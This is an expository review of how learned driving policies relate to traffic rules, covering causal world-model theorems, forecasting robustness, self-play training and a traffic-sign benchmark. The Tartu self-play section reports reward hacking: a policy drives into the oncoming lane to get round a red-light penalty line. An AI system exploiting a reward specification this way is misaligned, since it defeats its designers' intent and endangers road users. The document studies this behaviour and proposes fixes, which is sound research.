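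The extension has its own conditions. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), a workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, uses a self-driving car as an example because it affects lane occupancy and other drivers' behaviour. The paper's algorithm needs optimal policies and assumes knowledge of how the agent's action directly changes its surroundings. For a car, that would include how the driver behind reacts to braking, which is a large part of what a driving policy has to learn. No real policy is optimal, and an earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an extension to policies with limited regret as work in progress.

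The remaining assumption is that no single policy is best under every shift. If needless stops carried no penalty, a car that always stopped would be optimal under every shift without any information about arms or children.

### New goals, randomness and averages

A second theorem replaces changing environments with changing goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out any sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to extract from its choices an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

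√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate improves as the agent handles longer sequences. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action, so such agents need no model.

The bound is loose for rare events. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.3 is at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be up to 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Many traffic rules guard against such rare events.

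Richens and colleagues also show that handling new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than handling new goals. A driving policy has much the same goal on every trip, while signs, signals and other drivers vary, so the 2024 theorem applies better to driving.

Two papers from 2026 bring the goal-based result closer to real systems. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe, such as a street where a bus hides the pavement. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over a set of test tasks. This is more realistic because developers usually measure averages, but Nayebi stresses that such a result can only show that an agent must represent the distinctions its tasks test.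 If stop arms broke on one bus in 10,000, the arm-only policy's regret of 29.3 would add only about 0.003 to its average loss per bus, which a developer looking at the average might never notice.

None of these theorems shows that an agent uses its model to plan (Richens and colleagues say this of their own result) or that it could explain its decisions. Some newer driving systems can answer causal questions in words. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) includes questions such as whether the car would still be driving the same way if the light turned green. The right answer may be yes, because a slow vehicle ahead would hold the car back anyway. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), results on that benchmark show no correlation between how well driving models answer causal questions and how accurately they predict the car's path. A good verbal explanation is therefore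 poor evidence about the policy. The finding is not evidence against the theorems, though, because accuracy on ordinary recorded paths does not measure robustness.

### Where lawmakers' reasons come in

The theorem requires a model of the variables that affect the utility, directly or through the agent's decision. The child matters directly, and the arm matters as a proxy because the policy's decision depends on it. The model must also represent that the arm extends because children are about to cross, and that it can fail while they still cross. For a protective rule, such a model comes close to an understanding of what the sign is for, though it would not need to include the existence of a legislature.

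For a coordination rule such as driving on the left, the model has to include other drivers' expectations but not why lawmakers chose left over right, because the reason for that choice doesn't affect what happens at a junction today.

Some traffic rules exist for reasons that the causal model leaves out. Suppose a town lowers a speed limit to reduce noise at night, but the policy's utility counts only collisions, delay and fines. Noise affects none of these, so the policy could be robust in every way the theorem covers without representing the town's reason. If the sign fell down, the policy might correctly predict that driving faster was safe, speed up and wake residents. If the utility also counted traffic noise, the model would include the town's reason.

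The same goes for legality. A utility that counts only injuries gives a policy no reason to wait at a red light on an empty road. If the utility also penalises unlawful driving, the scope of each rule matters, including its exceptions. Where a rule's wording is unclear, as with a school bus whose lamps flash but whose arm has jammed, a court might consider what the legislature was trying to prevent. The legislature's purpose would then help determine whether the car had broken the law, and a policy that had to be right about such cases would need some representation of that purpose.

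The theorem supports the claim that, to withstand a very wide range of changes, a driving policy must represent the hazards and expectations behind traffic rules, but only to the extent that these affect the outcomes its designers use to judge it. This is narrower than the claim that driving policies must understand why the rules exist.

### The case for covering the shifts in training

That last condition allows a serious objection, because no car has to withstand every mixture of interventions on every variable. If developers can list the changes that matter and include them in training, a policy that doesn't meet the theorem's standard may still be robust enough.

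Statisticians have studied this trade-off. *Anchor regression* (2018) notes that a predictor that uses only true causes works best when interventions on its inputs can be arbitrarily strong, but is often too conservative otherwise, and proposes protecting against shifts up to a chosen size. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) also observes that causal models often predict worse than alternatives when shifts are bounded. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) shows how more varied training data can extend protection to more kinds of shift. A cue can be worth using even if it isn't the cause, as when a driver with the sun in their eyes watches the car ahead. However, these methods are about prediction and mostly consider disturbances that vary in size, and a stop arm that never extends is a large disturbance.

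More direct evidence comes from *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), which compared models that had the correct causal graph with models that had none. When both trained on the same data and could observe the whole scene, they did equally well outside the training conditions. This suggests that the data mattered more than the graph. The graph helped when the agents could see only part of the scene and when the layout changed, both of which are common in driving.

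Caution can also substitute for knowledge. In the school bus example, a policy that stops at every unloading bus never has a regret above 1, whatever happens to the arm or the children. If a developer accepts a regret of 1, this policy is robust under every shift in the theorem, and it needs no information about either. The theorem's guarantee applies when δ is small, and a δ of 1 is too large to infer anything from the policy's choices. For many failures, "if in doubt, stop" may be all the understanding a car needs, provided that stopping does little harm. Stopping does much more harm on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine, and robotaxis that stopped at dark signals have blocked traffic.

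### Rare and unforeseen cases

The usual reply is that training is least likely to cover the dangerous shifts. If one stop arm in 10,000 is broken, a million recorded encounters with unloading buses include about 100 broken arms, and a child crosses at about 30 of them. Even common manoeuvres can be scarce. *CausalVAD* (2026) notes that nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, contains far more straight driving than turning, so a model can learn that going straight is the default. The paper's training method, designed to remove such false associations, made the planner less sensitive to errors in the car's measured speed. This shows that causal training can help, but not that a policy needs it.

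Once someone has thought of broken arms, a simulation can include as many as a developer wants, but combinations of faults are harder to cover. If 20 features of a scene can each be normal or faulty, there are more than a million combinations, and no one will check them all. A causal model needs to represent only how each feature behaves, and can derive the combinations from that.

A defender of training coverage can argue that neural networks generalise from some combinations to others, so a policy trained on a few thousand might handle the rest. But if it did so with low regret across the whole range, the theorem implies that it would have learned the causal model without anyone building one in. Whether ordinary training produces such a policy is still disputed. Richens and Everitt note that an incentive to learn a causal model does not help if the training data do not contain enough information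 to identify it.

Stopping when unsure also fails if the policy is wrongly confident. Suppose it has seen 10,000 buses with a folded arm and no child crossing at any of them. A standard estimate of the chance of a child at the next such bus is 1 in 10,002, about a hundredth of the level at which stopping becomes worthwhile. The policy would therefore drive past a bus whose arm was broken. A policy that modelled what makes the arm extend could detect that an open door is inconsistent with a folded arm. A simple detector of unusual scenes might flag the same mismatch without any causal knowledge, though it would also stop the car for many harmless oddities. Under the assumptions used here, stopping for every flagged scene would still be worthwhile if at least one in every hundred or so had a child crossing.

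## Predicting other road users without the rules they follow

A driving policy relies on predictions about other road users, most of whom follow traffic rules. Motion forecasting, the prediction of their paths over the next few seconds, does not require a model of those rules. Drivers who obey the same signals and conventions move in regular patterns, which a network can learn from recorded movement. The forecasts stay accurate as long as the drivers, the place and the car's own behaviour resemble those in the recordings.

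### From past tracks to a planned path

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasting task. The forecaster receives the recent positions and speeds of the target road user and others nearby (one second of them in the paper's experiments), the road layout, and traffic lights or speed limits where the data include them. It returns a probability distribution over the target's path for the next several seconds, usually as about six candidate paths, each with a probability and a margin of uncertainty around every point. Some newer forecasters work like language models. The one in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) generates the movements of several road users together, one time step at a time.

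Developers then compare the forecast with what the road user did. The usual measure, minADE, is the average distance between the real path and the closest candidate path over all time steps. A second measure, minFDE, uses only the distance at the last step.

Both measures ignore the other candidates, so a forecaster can score well without having learned the rule that applies. Suppose a car is approaching a traffic light and the forecaster proposes one path that stops at the line and one that continues. Whatever the light shows, one of the two will be nearly right, so the error will be close to zero. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) also reports a stricter measure that adds (1 − *p*)² to the final error, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the best path. The added penalty is 0.25 for a forecaster that gives each path 50% regardless of the light,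 and 0.0004 for one that uses the light and gives the right path 98%.

The planner then has to choose a path for the car that avoids the predicted ones. Bouzidi and colleagues compared a planner that uses only the most probable forecast with one that also keeps a contingency plan for the less probable ones, in 50 simulated scenes that required the car to interact with someone. Even with perfect forecasts, the first planner was at fault for a collision in 12% of scenes, against 2% for the second. Better accuracy on recordings did not reliably improve the driving. A forecaster cut to a seventh of its size had slightly larger errors than the original (0.64 m against 0.60 m), yet with the contingency planner it led to collisions in 2% of scenes instead of 8%. That is one collision against four, so the ranking could easily be luck, but the result does not support trying to reduce forecast errors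 by a few more centimetres.

Policies without a separate forecasting module also seem to predict what other road users will do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), altering three policies' internal predictions of another vehicle changed the policies' own plans in 113 of 181 cases. A wrong prediction about another road user can therefore cause the car to make a wrong move, and Waymo's school bus violations followed a change to its prediction method.

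### When several drivers obey the same light

At a red light, a forecaster can use either the light or the cars stopping in the next lane to predict that a car will stop. Either cue works in most recordings because the light causes all of the cars to stop. But the next lane is not a reliable cue when it has its own turn arrow or is empty.

Public data may lead forecasting models to rely on the movements of nearby road users. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71.7% of the traffic signal states in that dataset, one of the most widely used collections of recorded traffic, were missing or unknown. The main reason is that the recording car's cameras capture only the lights facing its own approach. To predict traffic on the other approaches, a network trained on these recordings often has only the movements of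 other road users to use as evidence.

The first large test of how much forecasters depend on irrelevant road users used the same dataset. For *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each 20-second scene and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the recording car's driver. They told the labellers to include anyone they were unsure about, and counted a road user as relevant if even one labeller had marked it. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant. The researchers then deleted all the others from the scene and ran the forecasters again. Since no labeller thought the deleted road users had influenced the driver, the forecast of the driver's path should have stayed the same.

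The prediction error changed by 25–38% of its original value, depending on the model. Most scenes changed little, but in some the error shifted by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight. The 25–38% figure counts both increases and decreases in error. The error fell in 43% of scenes and average error rose by only about 2–8%, so the test mainly showed that the models' predictions were unstable rather than much less accurate.

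Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. Forecasters may overfit to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or their training data may include few streets this empty. Forecasters may also use parked and passing cars to infer where the road is, even though they receive a detailed map. In some scenes, the predicted paths did not follow the lanes on the map after the deletion, which supports this last explanation. Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced both the error and the instability.

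Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) dispute the conclusion in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. The labellers had been told not to trace chains of influence, such as when the first car in a queue makes each car behind it brake. People who make no difference individually may also make one together, so deleting all of them can change what the driver would have done. Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians, then removed one pedestrian at a time and reran the simulation to measure the true effect. Forecasters were already fairly stable when an irrelevant pedestrian was removed. Their errors about the effect of removing a relevant one were around ten times larger, and they particularly underestimated influence that passed through a third person. This suggests that the greater danger is a forecaster that reacts too little to someone who matters. However, the simulated pedestrians followed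 a simple collision-avoidance program, so the result may not carry over to traffic.

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) returned to real driving and repeated the deletion of irrelevant road users with two newer forecasters. The forecasters' error changed by 12.7% and 17.0%, less than in 2022, but the models and the amount of training data also differed. Deleting relevant road users changed the error by 61.7% and 72.7%, so these forecasters do respond more to the relevant ones. Jost and colleagues also trained one forecaster five times on the same data with different random seeds. The copies agreed on which road users improved the forecast barely more often than chance, though they should have agreed if the network had learned who responds to whom.

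Navarro and colleagues trained forecasters on scenes with fewer irrelevant road users and tested them on the most crowded 15%, with the irrelevant ones deleted. Average error rose by about 24%, compared with less than 1% when they split the scenes at random. The deletion does not explain all of that increase. It could not affect their simplest forecaster, which uses only the car's own past track, yet that forecaster's error still rose by 6%, presumably because the crowded scenes were harder. Error rose by 23–35% for the four forecasters whose input included other road users.

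### When local habits change

Drivers in different places also respond differently to the same scene. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict whether a car on a motorway would change lanes within four seconds, using German and Hong Kong recordings. Accuracy was 85.44% when training and test data came from the same place, and fell to 71.94% when they came from different places. Always guessing "stays in lane" would score 50%, so the network lost more than a third of its advantage over that guess. Hong Kong drives on the left, but the researchers mirrored its data, so the side of the road does not explain the fall. Different driving habits might explain it, as might differences between the twelve stretches of road. Training on both places raised accuracy to as much as 86.84%,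 which suggests that one network can learn both sets of habits if it is trained on both.

Without the mirroring, a policy can fail much more crudely. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, controlling four simulated cars in Boston. One drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none of the four reaches its destination. After the policy adapted to Boston without recordings of local drivers, all four cars kept right and reached their destinations. This is a single illustrated case, but it shows how badly a policy can drive when it follows the wrong local convention for coordinating traffic.

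Tests within one city can conceal such problems. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), two driving models crossed a wide Boston junction without lane markings by following the path the training drives had taken. When the training data came from elsewhere, one of them turned right and left the road. Giving a forecaster the traffic rules as prior knowledge seems to help when it is trained in one city and used in another. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) reports smaller drops in performance between Boston and Singapore than competing models had, though the advantage was modest when the model trained in Boston.

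Pedestrians also have local habits, and developers need realistic pedestrians in simulation. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. The pedestrian perceives the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, with some error, and can stop, walk, run or step back. The cars obey traffic lights that the pedestrian cannot see, and the researchers had switched off yielding to pedestrians, so the pedestrian has to learn when to cross by observing how the cars move. The table gives its results in the training town and on a map not used in training, where traffic was about as dense.

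| Setting | Crossed safely | Did not cross | Hit by a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, no further training | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

On the new map, collisions rose by about a quarter, but the success rate barely changed because the pedestrian also waited less often. Further training reversed only part of the rise in collisions.

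Wang and colleagues also moved the pedestrian to a setting where drivers yielded much more. Collision risk was low from the start, and further training mainly changed how the pedestrian crossed. It hesitated less, gave up fewer crossings, ran and stepped back less, and walked more. Traffic there was also slower and lighter, so yielding alone may not account for the change. The move was also in the safer direction, because a pedestrian trained among drivers who never yield is over-cautious among drivers who do. The study did not test the opposite move, in which a pedestrian trained among courteous drivers might walk out in front of drivers who don't yield.

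### When the car's own action changes the answer

Most forecasters predict what other road users will do from the past alone. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls this passive prediction and argues that a planner instead needs to answer "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" For example, a driver on a busy road may hold a steady speed until another car begins to merge, and then make room. A passive forecast would miss that response, so a car that relies on it may wait indefinitely for a gap. According to *INTERACT* (2026), most forecasting models still leave out the self-driving car's intended movement. Its system adds this information to an existing forecaster without retraining.

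Adding the intended movement does not fully solve the problem, because recordings show only the merges that human drivers chose to make. Suppose half of approaching drivers would brake for a merging car and half would not, and that human drivers can tell them apart by small signs, such as easing off slightly. They merge only in front of drivers who will brake, so the approaching driver brakes in every recorded merge. A forecaster that misses those signs learns that P(brake | merge) is 1, which fits the recordings perfectly. If the policy then merges without regard to the signs, only half the drivers brake, so P(brake | do(merge)) is 0.5.

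A closed-loop test can reveal this failure only if the simulated drivers react to the car. In Bouzidi and colleagues' simulation, the other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, which made the forecasters easier to compare but meant the test could not reveal this failure.

### When other drivers are good evidence

A policy should still attend to what other drivers do, because their behaviour may be the best information available where a light is hidden or a sign has fallen. Yan and colleagues used drivers' behaviour to repair the traffic-light data in the Waymo dataset. A car that approaches the stop line at speed without slowing probably has a green light, and one that brakes to a halt probably has a red. Combining such clues, they filled in every missing signal state and corrected some that looked wrong. The share of cars that appeared to run a red light fell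 from 15.7% to 2.9%. That drop somewhat overstates how well the method works, since it chooses signal states partly so that few drivers break them, and it may have relabelled some real violations as green lights. To infer a signal at a given moment, the method also uses movements recorded afterwards, which a car on the road does not have.

The method depends on knowing the rules. It leaves out cars turning right, because many American junctions allow that turn on red, and it assumes that a signal never gives green to two conflicting streams of traffic. A network that had learned only to infer a green light from moving cars would misread every right turn on red.

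Other drivers' behaviour is also weaker evidence when they are copying one another. Suppose a school bus has stopped and its arm and lamps have both failed. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of a child crossing, and that stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 1%. A driver ahead, who has a better view, passes the bus. If such drivers stop for 90% of crossing children and never stop otherwise, the chance of a child is now 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.7), or about 4%, and the car should still stop. If a second driver has looked independently and also passes, the chance falls to about 0.4% and driving on is reasonable. But if the second driver just copied the first, the chance is still 4%. A policy that counts passing cars without accounting for what each driver could see will copy the first driver's mistake, and will become more confident with each car that follows.

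One car waiting at a crosswalk, however, is a good reason to stop, even if its driver is wrong nine times out of ten, because an unnecessary stop there does little harm.

When a rule coordinates traffic, the safety of an action depends partly on what other drivers are doing. If cars at a dead traffic signal are taking turns, a policy can infer that the all-way stop is in force and that the next driver will probably wait. If drivers on the main road are driving through without stopping, that is reliable evidence that the next one will not stop either, and a car that insisted on its turn could be hit. California law still requires the car to stop, whatever the other drivers do, but a policy that used the same prediction to decide what it was allowed to do would drive through with them.

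## Which traffic rules emerge from self-play

A policy that learns from human drivers can also learn their mistakes. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which many copies of one policy drive among one another in simulation, with no human drivers involved in training. Such a policy can learn a traffic rule only if the reward or the map specifies it, or if following it earns more reward when many cars share a road.

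### Practice instead of examples

The best-known self-play system is Apple's Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Its simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Each driver receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles, the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights and its next destinations, but no camera images. Early in training, the drivers leave their lanes and crash. Training makes actions more likely when they earn more reward than expected. Every driver runs on the same network, so the surrounding traffic improves at the same pace. Drivers can learn to merge without demonstrations because a driver that merges without crashing reaches its destination and collects the reward. A full run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics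 processors.

In Gigaflow, drivers earn 1 point for each destination they reach. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, harsh acceleration, reversing and driving against the lane direction. Driving on the correct side doesn't emerge by itself, because the map marks each lane's direction and the reward enforces it.

The simulator draws new weights for most of these terms for each driver in each episode. The penalty for running a red light, for example, can be anything from 0 to 1. Drivers receive their own weights as an input but can't see anyone else's, so they have to cope with neighbours who may run a light or, rarely, drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake at random. The simulator also removes some traffic lights, switches off others and leaves a few permanently green. If these faults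 are independent, a given light works normally in only about half of all episodes.

For testing, the researchers can choose a cautious set of weights without retraining. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, against 90, 92 and 83 for the best hand-written expert. It also beat specialised planners on two benchmarks built from recordings of real traffic. In a simulation where every driver was a cautious copy of the policy, the copies averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, though that figure reflects both how safely they drive and how compatible their driving is.

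### Conventions without a rulebook

Gigaflow's reward includes several traffic rules, but an older experiment left them out. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) rewarded simulated drivers for reaching a destination quickly and smoothly without crashing or leaving the road. The drivers still began to stop at signals and keep to lanes, and at one junction whoever arrived first also left first about 85% of the time.

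These drivers received the signals only as numbers, so the researchers had to watch each trained policy to find out which number it treated as red. The drivers had learned to use the signal to take turns, and the meaning of each number was a convention among them. They obeyed the signal only as much as they needed to. A driver alone on the road did not need it, and violations became rarer as the researchers added cars or made the sensors noisier.

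In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) found that some training runs in a simple traffic game settled on driving on the left and others on the right. This is good evidence that a coordination rule can arise from the problem it solves, though which version arises is partly chance. Drivers did well with partners from their own run and worse with partners from a run that had settled on the other side. Adding a few observations of local drivers to the training led the learned policy to adopt their convention.

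Adding human driving data also helps in a modern simulator. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with rewards only for reaching its goal, avoiding crashes and staying on the road. The policy caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenes when driving among replayed human traffic. Adding a penalty for straying from a model that imitated 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate to 0.7%, and the cars kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions. However, the replayed drivers couldn't react to the policy's car, and the study didn't measure whether the policy obeyed signals or signs.

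### A policy trained on the streets of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), of the University of Tartu in Estonia, looked at individual rules in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They followed Gigaflow's approach but used a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to deploy the result. The map has 436 km of lanes and includes small residential streets, roundabouts, and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and places 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across, along with parked cars and pedestrians who walk along fixed paths. The traffic lights are off in half of the episodes.

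The table gives the reward for each behaviour. The simulator draws most weights at random, as in Gigaflow, so the penalties listed are the largest possible values. A time step is a tenth of a second.

| Behaviour | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −1, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −1, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
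| Crossing a stop line on red | −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | −0.01 per time step |
| Facing against the lane's direction | about −0.025 per time step |
| Keeping to the centre of the lane | Small reward, turning into a penalty further out |
| Moving forward at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per time step |
| Stopping at a stop sign or giving way | None |
| Letting a pedestrian cross | None |

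The random weights produced different kinds of driver. About 19% of vehicle pairs included at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, but these pairs accounted for 49% of collisions.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. One, called Deep Sets, processes each nearby object separately, keeps the strongest value of each feature and has a memory of earlier moments. The other, a Transformer, relates all the objects and road segments to one another but uses information only from the present moment. In eight to ten days of training, Deep Sets gathered 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer gathered 57, compared with Gigaflow's total of about 9,500.

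Both did much worse than Gigaflow on CARLA, as these results from its standard test routes show.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Red-light violations per km | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

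Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each red-light violation multiplies a route's score by 0.70 and each stop-sign violation by 0.80. A car that finishes its route without a collision but runs two red lights and a stop sign therefore scores 39 out of 100. Much of the gap between the Transformer's score and Gigaflow's comes from such violations. Across all three sets of routes, the Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, although it left its route or got stuck far more often.

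### Giving way without using the line

The stop-sign violations occurred because training included no reward for stopping. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated all of them as give-way signs. They watched recordings of 117 violations on CARLA. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction or none that the car had to interact with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle but did so before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

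So the policy had learned to wait when somebody was coming, although its training never rewarded it for stopping at stop signs. Making drivers wait for others is part of a stop sign's purpose, but a compulsory stop also gives them time to look for traffic that is hard to see. That extra time had no value in the Tartu simulator, where nothing hides the nearest 63 objects within 100 metres. Pal and colleagues' drivers obeyed signals more when their sensors were noisy, so some stopping might emerge if walls and parked vans blocked the view in the simulator. Sisask and colleagues say that future training must include hidden objects and detection errors, but they haven't tested how this would affect stopping.

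The researchers next tested whether the policy used stop lines to decide which car went first. In 63 scenarios on the Tartu map, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other facing a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scenario, so the policy was not relying on them.

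That works when both cars run the same policy. Human drivers on a main road expect the car on the side road to wait, and a car that pulls out in front of them relies on them to brake. On CARLA, where other software controls the traffic, two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop.

The policy was also inconsistent in yielding to pedestrians. It stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the researchers made the pedestrian walk, it gave way in 85%, by driving across behind the person in 71% and stopping in 14%. In the other 15% it cut across in front. The policy's inputs don't label pedestrians, so it probably treats them as small obstacles to avoid, which would explain why it gave way more often to people already walking into its path than to people waiting at the kerb. The pedestrians in training also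 never reacted to cars, so stopping couldn't prompt one to cross. *SHRED* (2026) trains pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles together, each with its own rewards, which might make a shared crosswalk convention easier to learn.

The rule of turning from the correct lane seemed to emerge almost perfectly. In 128 scenarios the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, and it failed to change lanes in time only once. The map may partly explain this, because the waypoints follow a network of lanes that contains only legal connections.

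### The way round a red line

The Transformer was penalised for running red lights, but it still broke this rule more often than any other on CARLA's standard routes. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 of these violations and estimate that about 84% happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. Their simulator penalises a car whose outline touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car is past the line but not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Most of these violations therefore come from the mismatch between the two definitions and are weak evidence about what the policy had learned.

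In the other 16%, the car went round the red light. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and entered the junction without the red-light penalty. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention. The penalty for facing directly against the traffic for two seconds is at most about 0.5, while the penalty for crossing the red line is up to 1.

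The collision penalty taught the policy to avoid visible cars, which is part of the purpose of a stop sign but doesn't require any concept of priority, so the policy never learned the rule itself. The penalty on the red line taught it the letter of a rule without the purpose. The car that went round the line still had a reason to avoid cross traffic it could see, but it didn't account for drivers with a green light not expecting anyone to enter from the side.

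*DriveZero* (2026) reports that adding a red-light reward to a policy that already received the state of the lights reduced violations from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six benchmark scores also fell, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have dropped the reward.

A better option is to define the violation more carefully. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, which would close this loophole. *TerraZero* (2026), a newer self-play simulator, also penalises stop-sign violations, and requires a car to stay below a set speed for a certain time before the stop line clears. Giving way is harder to specify, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded at a stop line. They propose adding human driving data for such cases. Other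 researchers write rewards directly from a highway code.

### Gigaflow's record at red lights

Gigaflow also penalises crossing a stop line on red, but it committed at most 0.04 red-light violations per km on any of the three sets of CARLA routes. If such a penalty taught a policy only to avoid the penalised act, Gigaflow should have found the same loophole. Sisask and colleagues find this puzzling because, as far as they know, the two systems model traffic lights in much the same way.

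The length of red lights doesn't explain the difference, because Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator both limit them to ten seconds. Gigaflow shrinks later rewards by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds of delay. A driver expecting 4 points from the rest of its trip would lose about 0.13 by waiting ten seconds and about 0.73 by waiting a minute. With a red-light penalty of 0.5, it would do better to run a one-minute light but wait at a ten-second one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore set the ten-second limit in training, and found that the policy also waited at longer lights in the benchmarks.

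The penalty for driving on the wrong side doesn't explain the difference either. Gigaflow's penalty grows with speed and Tartu's doesn't, but at their highest weights the two are equal at 9 m/s (about 32 km/h), and Tartu's is larger below that speed. Tartu's maximum penalty for crossing a red line is also four times Gigaflow's, relative to the reward for a waypoint.

Scale and maps are more plausible explanations. Gigaflow had a network ten times larger, far more training and, most importantly, training maps made by stretching and flipping CARLA's own. Its good record at red lights was measured only on CARLA. The scores on the two benchmarks with unfamiliar maps don't include red-light violations, so driving around a stop line there would have counted only if it caused a crash or took the car off the road.

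Gigaflow's record shows that a penalty tied to a stop line need not lead to reward hacking, but not that the policy had learned what red lights are for. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered the trained policy's red-light weight, it became more likely to run red lights, so at least part of its compliance depended on the penalty rather than on the danger of cross traffic. A direct test would run Gigaflow on an unfamiliar map where the stop lines cover only the entering lane, and retrain the Tartu policy with lines across the whole road.

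## What happens when signs are removed or altered

When the researchers in Tartu hid the stop lines from their policy, it drove much as before, because it had never learned to use them. Smirnova and colleagues hid the identity of the signs in their benchmark, TrafficSignBench, and found that driving suffers more when a policy has learned to obey signs.

### A benchmark built around signs

The signs come from the Russian traffic code, which follows the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. Each sign requires or prohibits an action. The benchmark leaves out warning signs, which only alert drivers to a hazard. Smirnova and colleagues checked six other countries and found equivalents for most of the signs in each. The lowest share was 84%, in France.

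The 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario, because some only end a restriction or duplicate another sign's effect. Six types concern priority at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks, and four concern speed limits, including minimum speeds. Eight involve obstacles or closed space, such as a detour around something in the road or a lane reserved for buses. The other eleven restrict the route, with one-way streets, no-entry signs, and banned or compulsory turns.

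The streets come from real maps of Moscow, and the researchers added the signs. They arranged the scenes so that a car would rarely comply by accident. In a give-way scene, a convoy sets off along the main road just as the car approaches. In a routing scene, two roads lead to the destination and the shorter one is forbidden. Each scenario type has 20 test maps with ten variations each, for a total of 5,800 test scenes. An automatic checker for each rule records violations.

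The main score counts a drive as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. If obedience alone were enough, a car that crashed before reaching a forbidden turn would pass.

Eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. CaRL, a reinforcement learning planner, scored lowest, although it reached its destination most often and had the best conventional driving score. None of the eight had explicit access to the rules, so these results are stronger evidence about ordinary training and benchmarks than about what such planners could learn.

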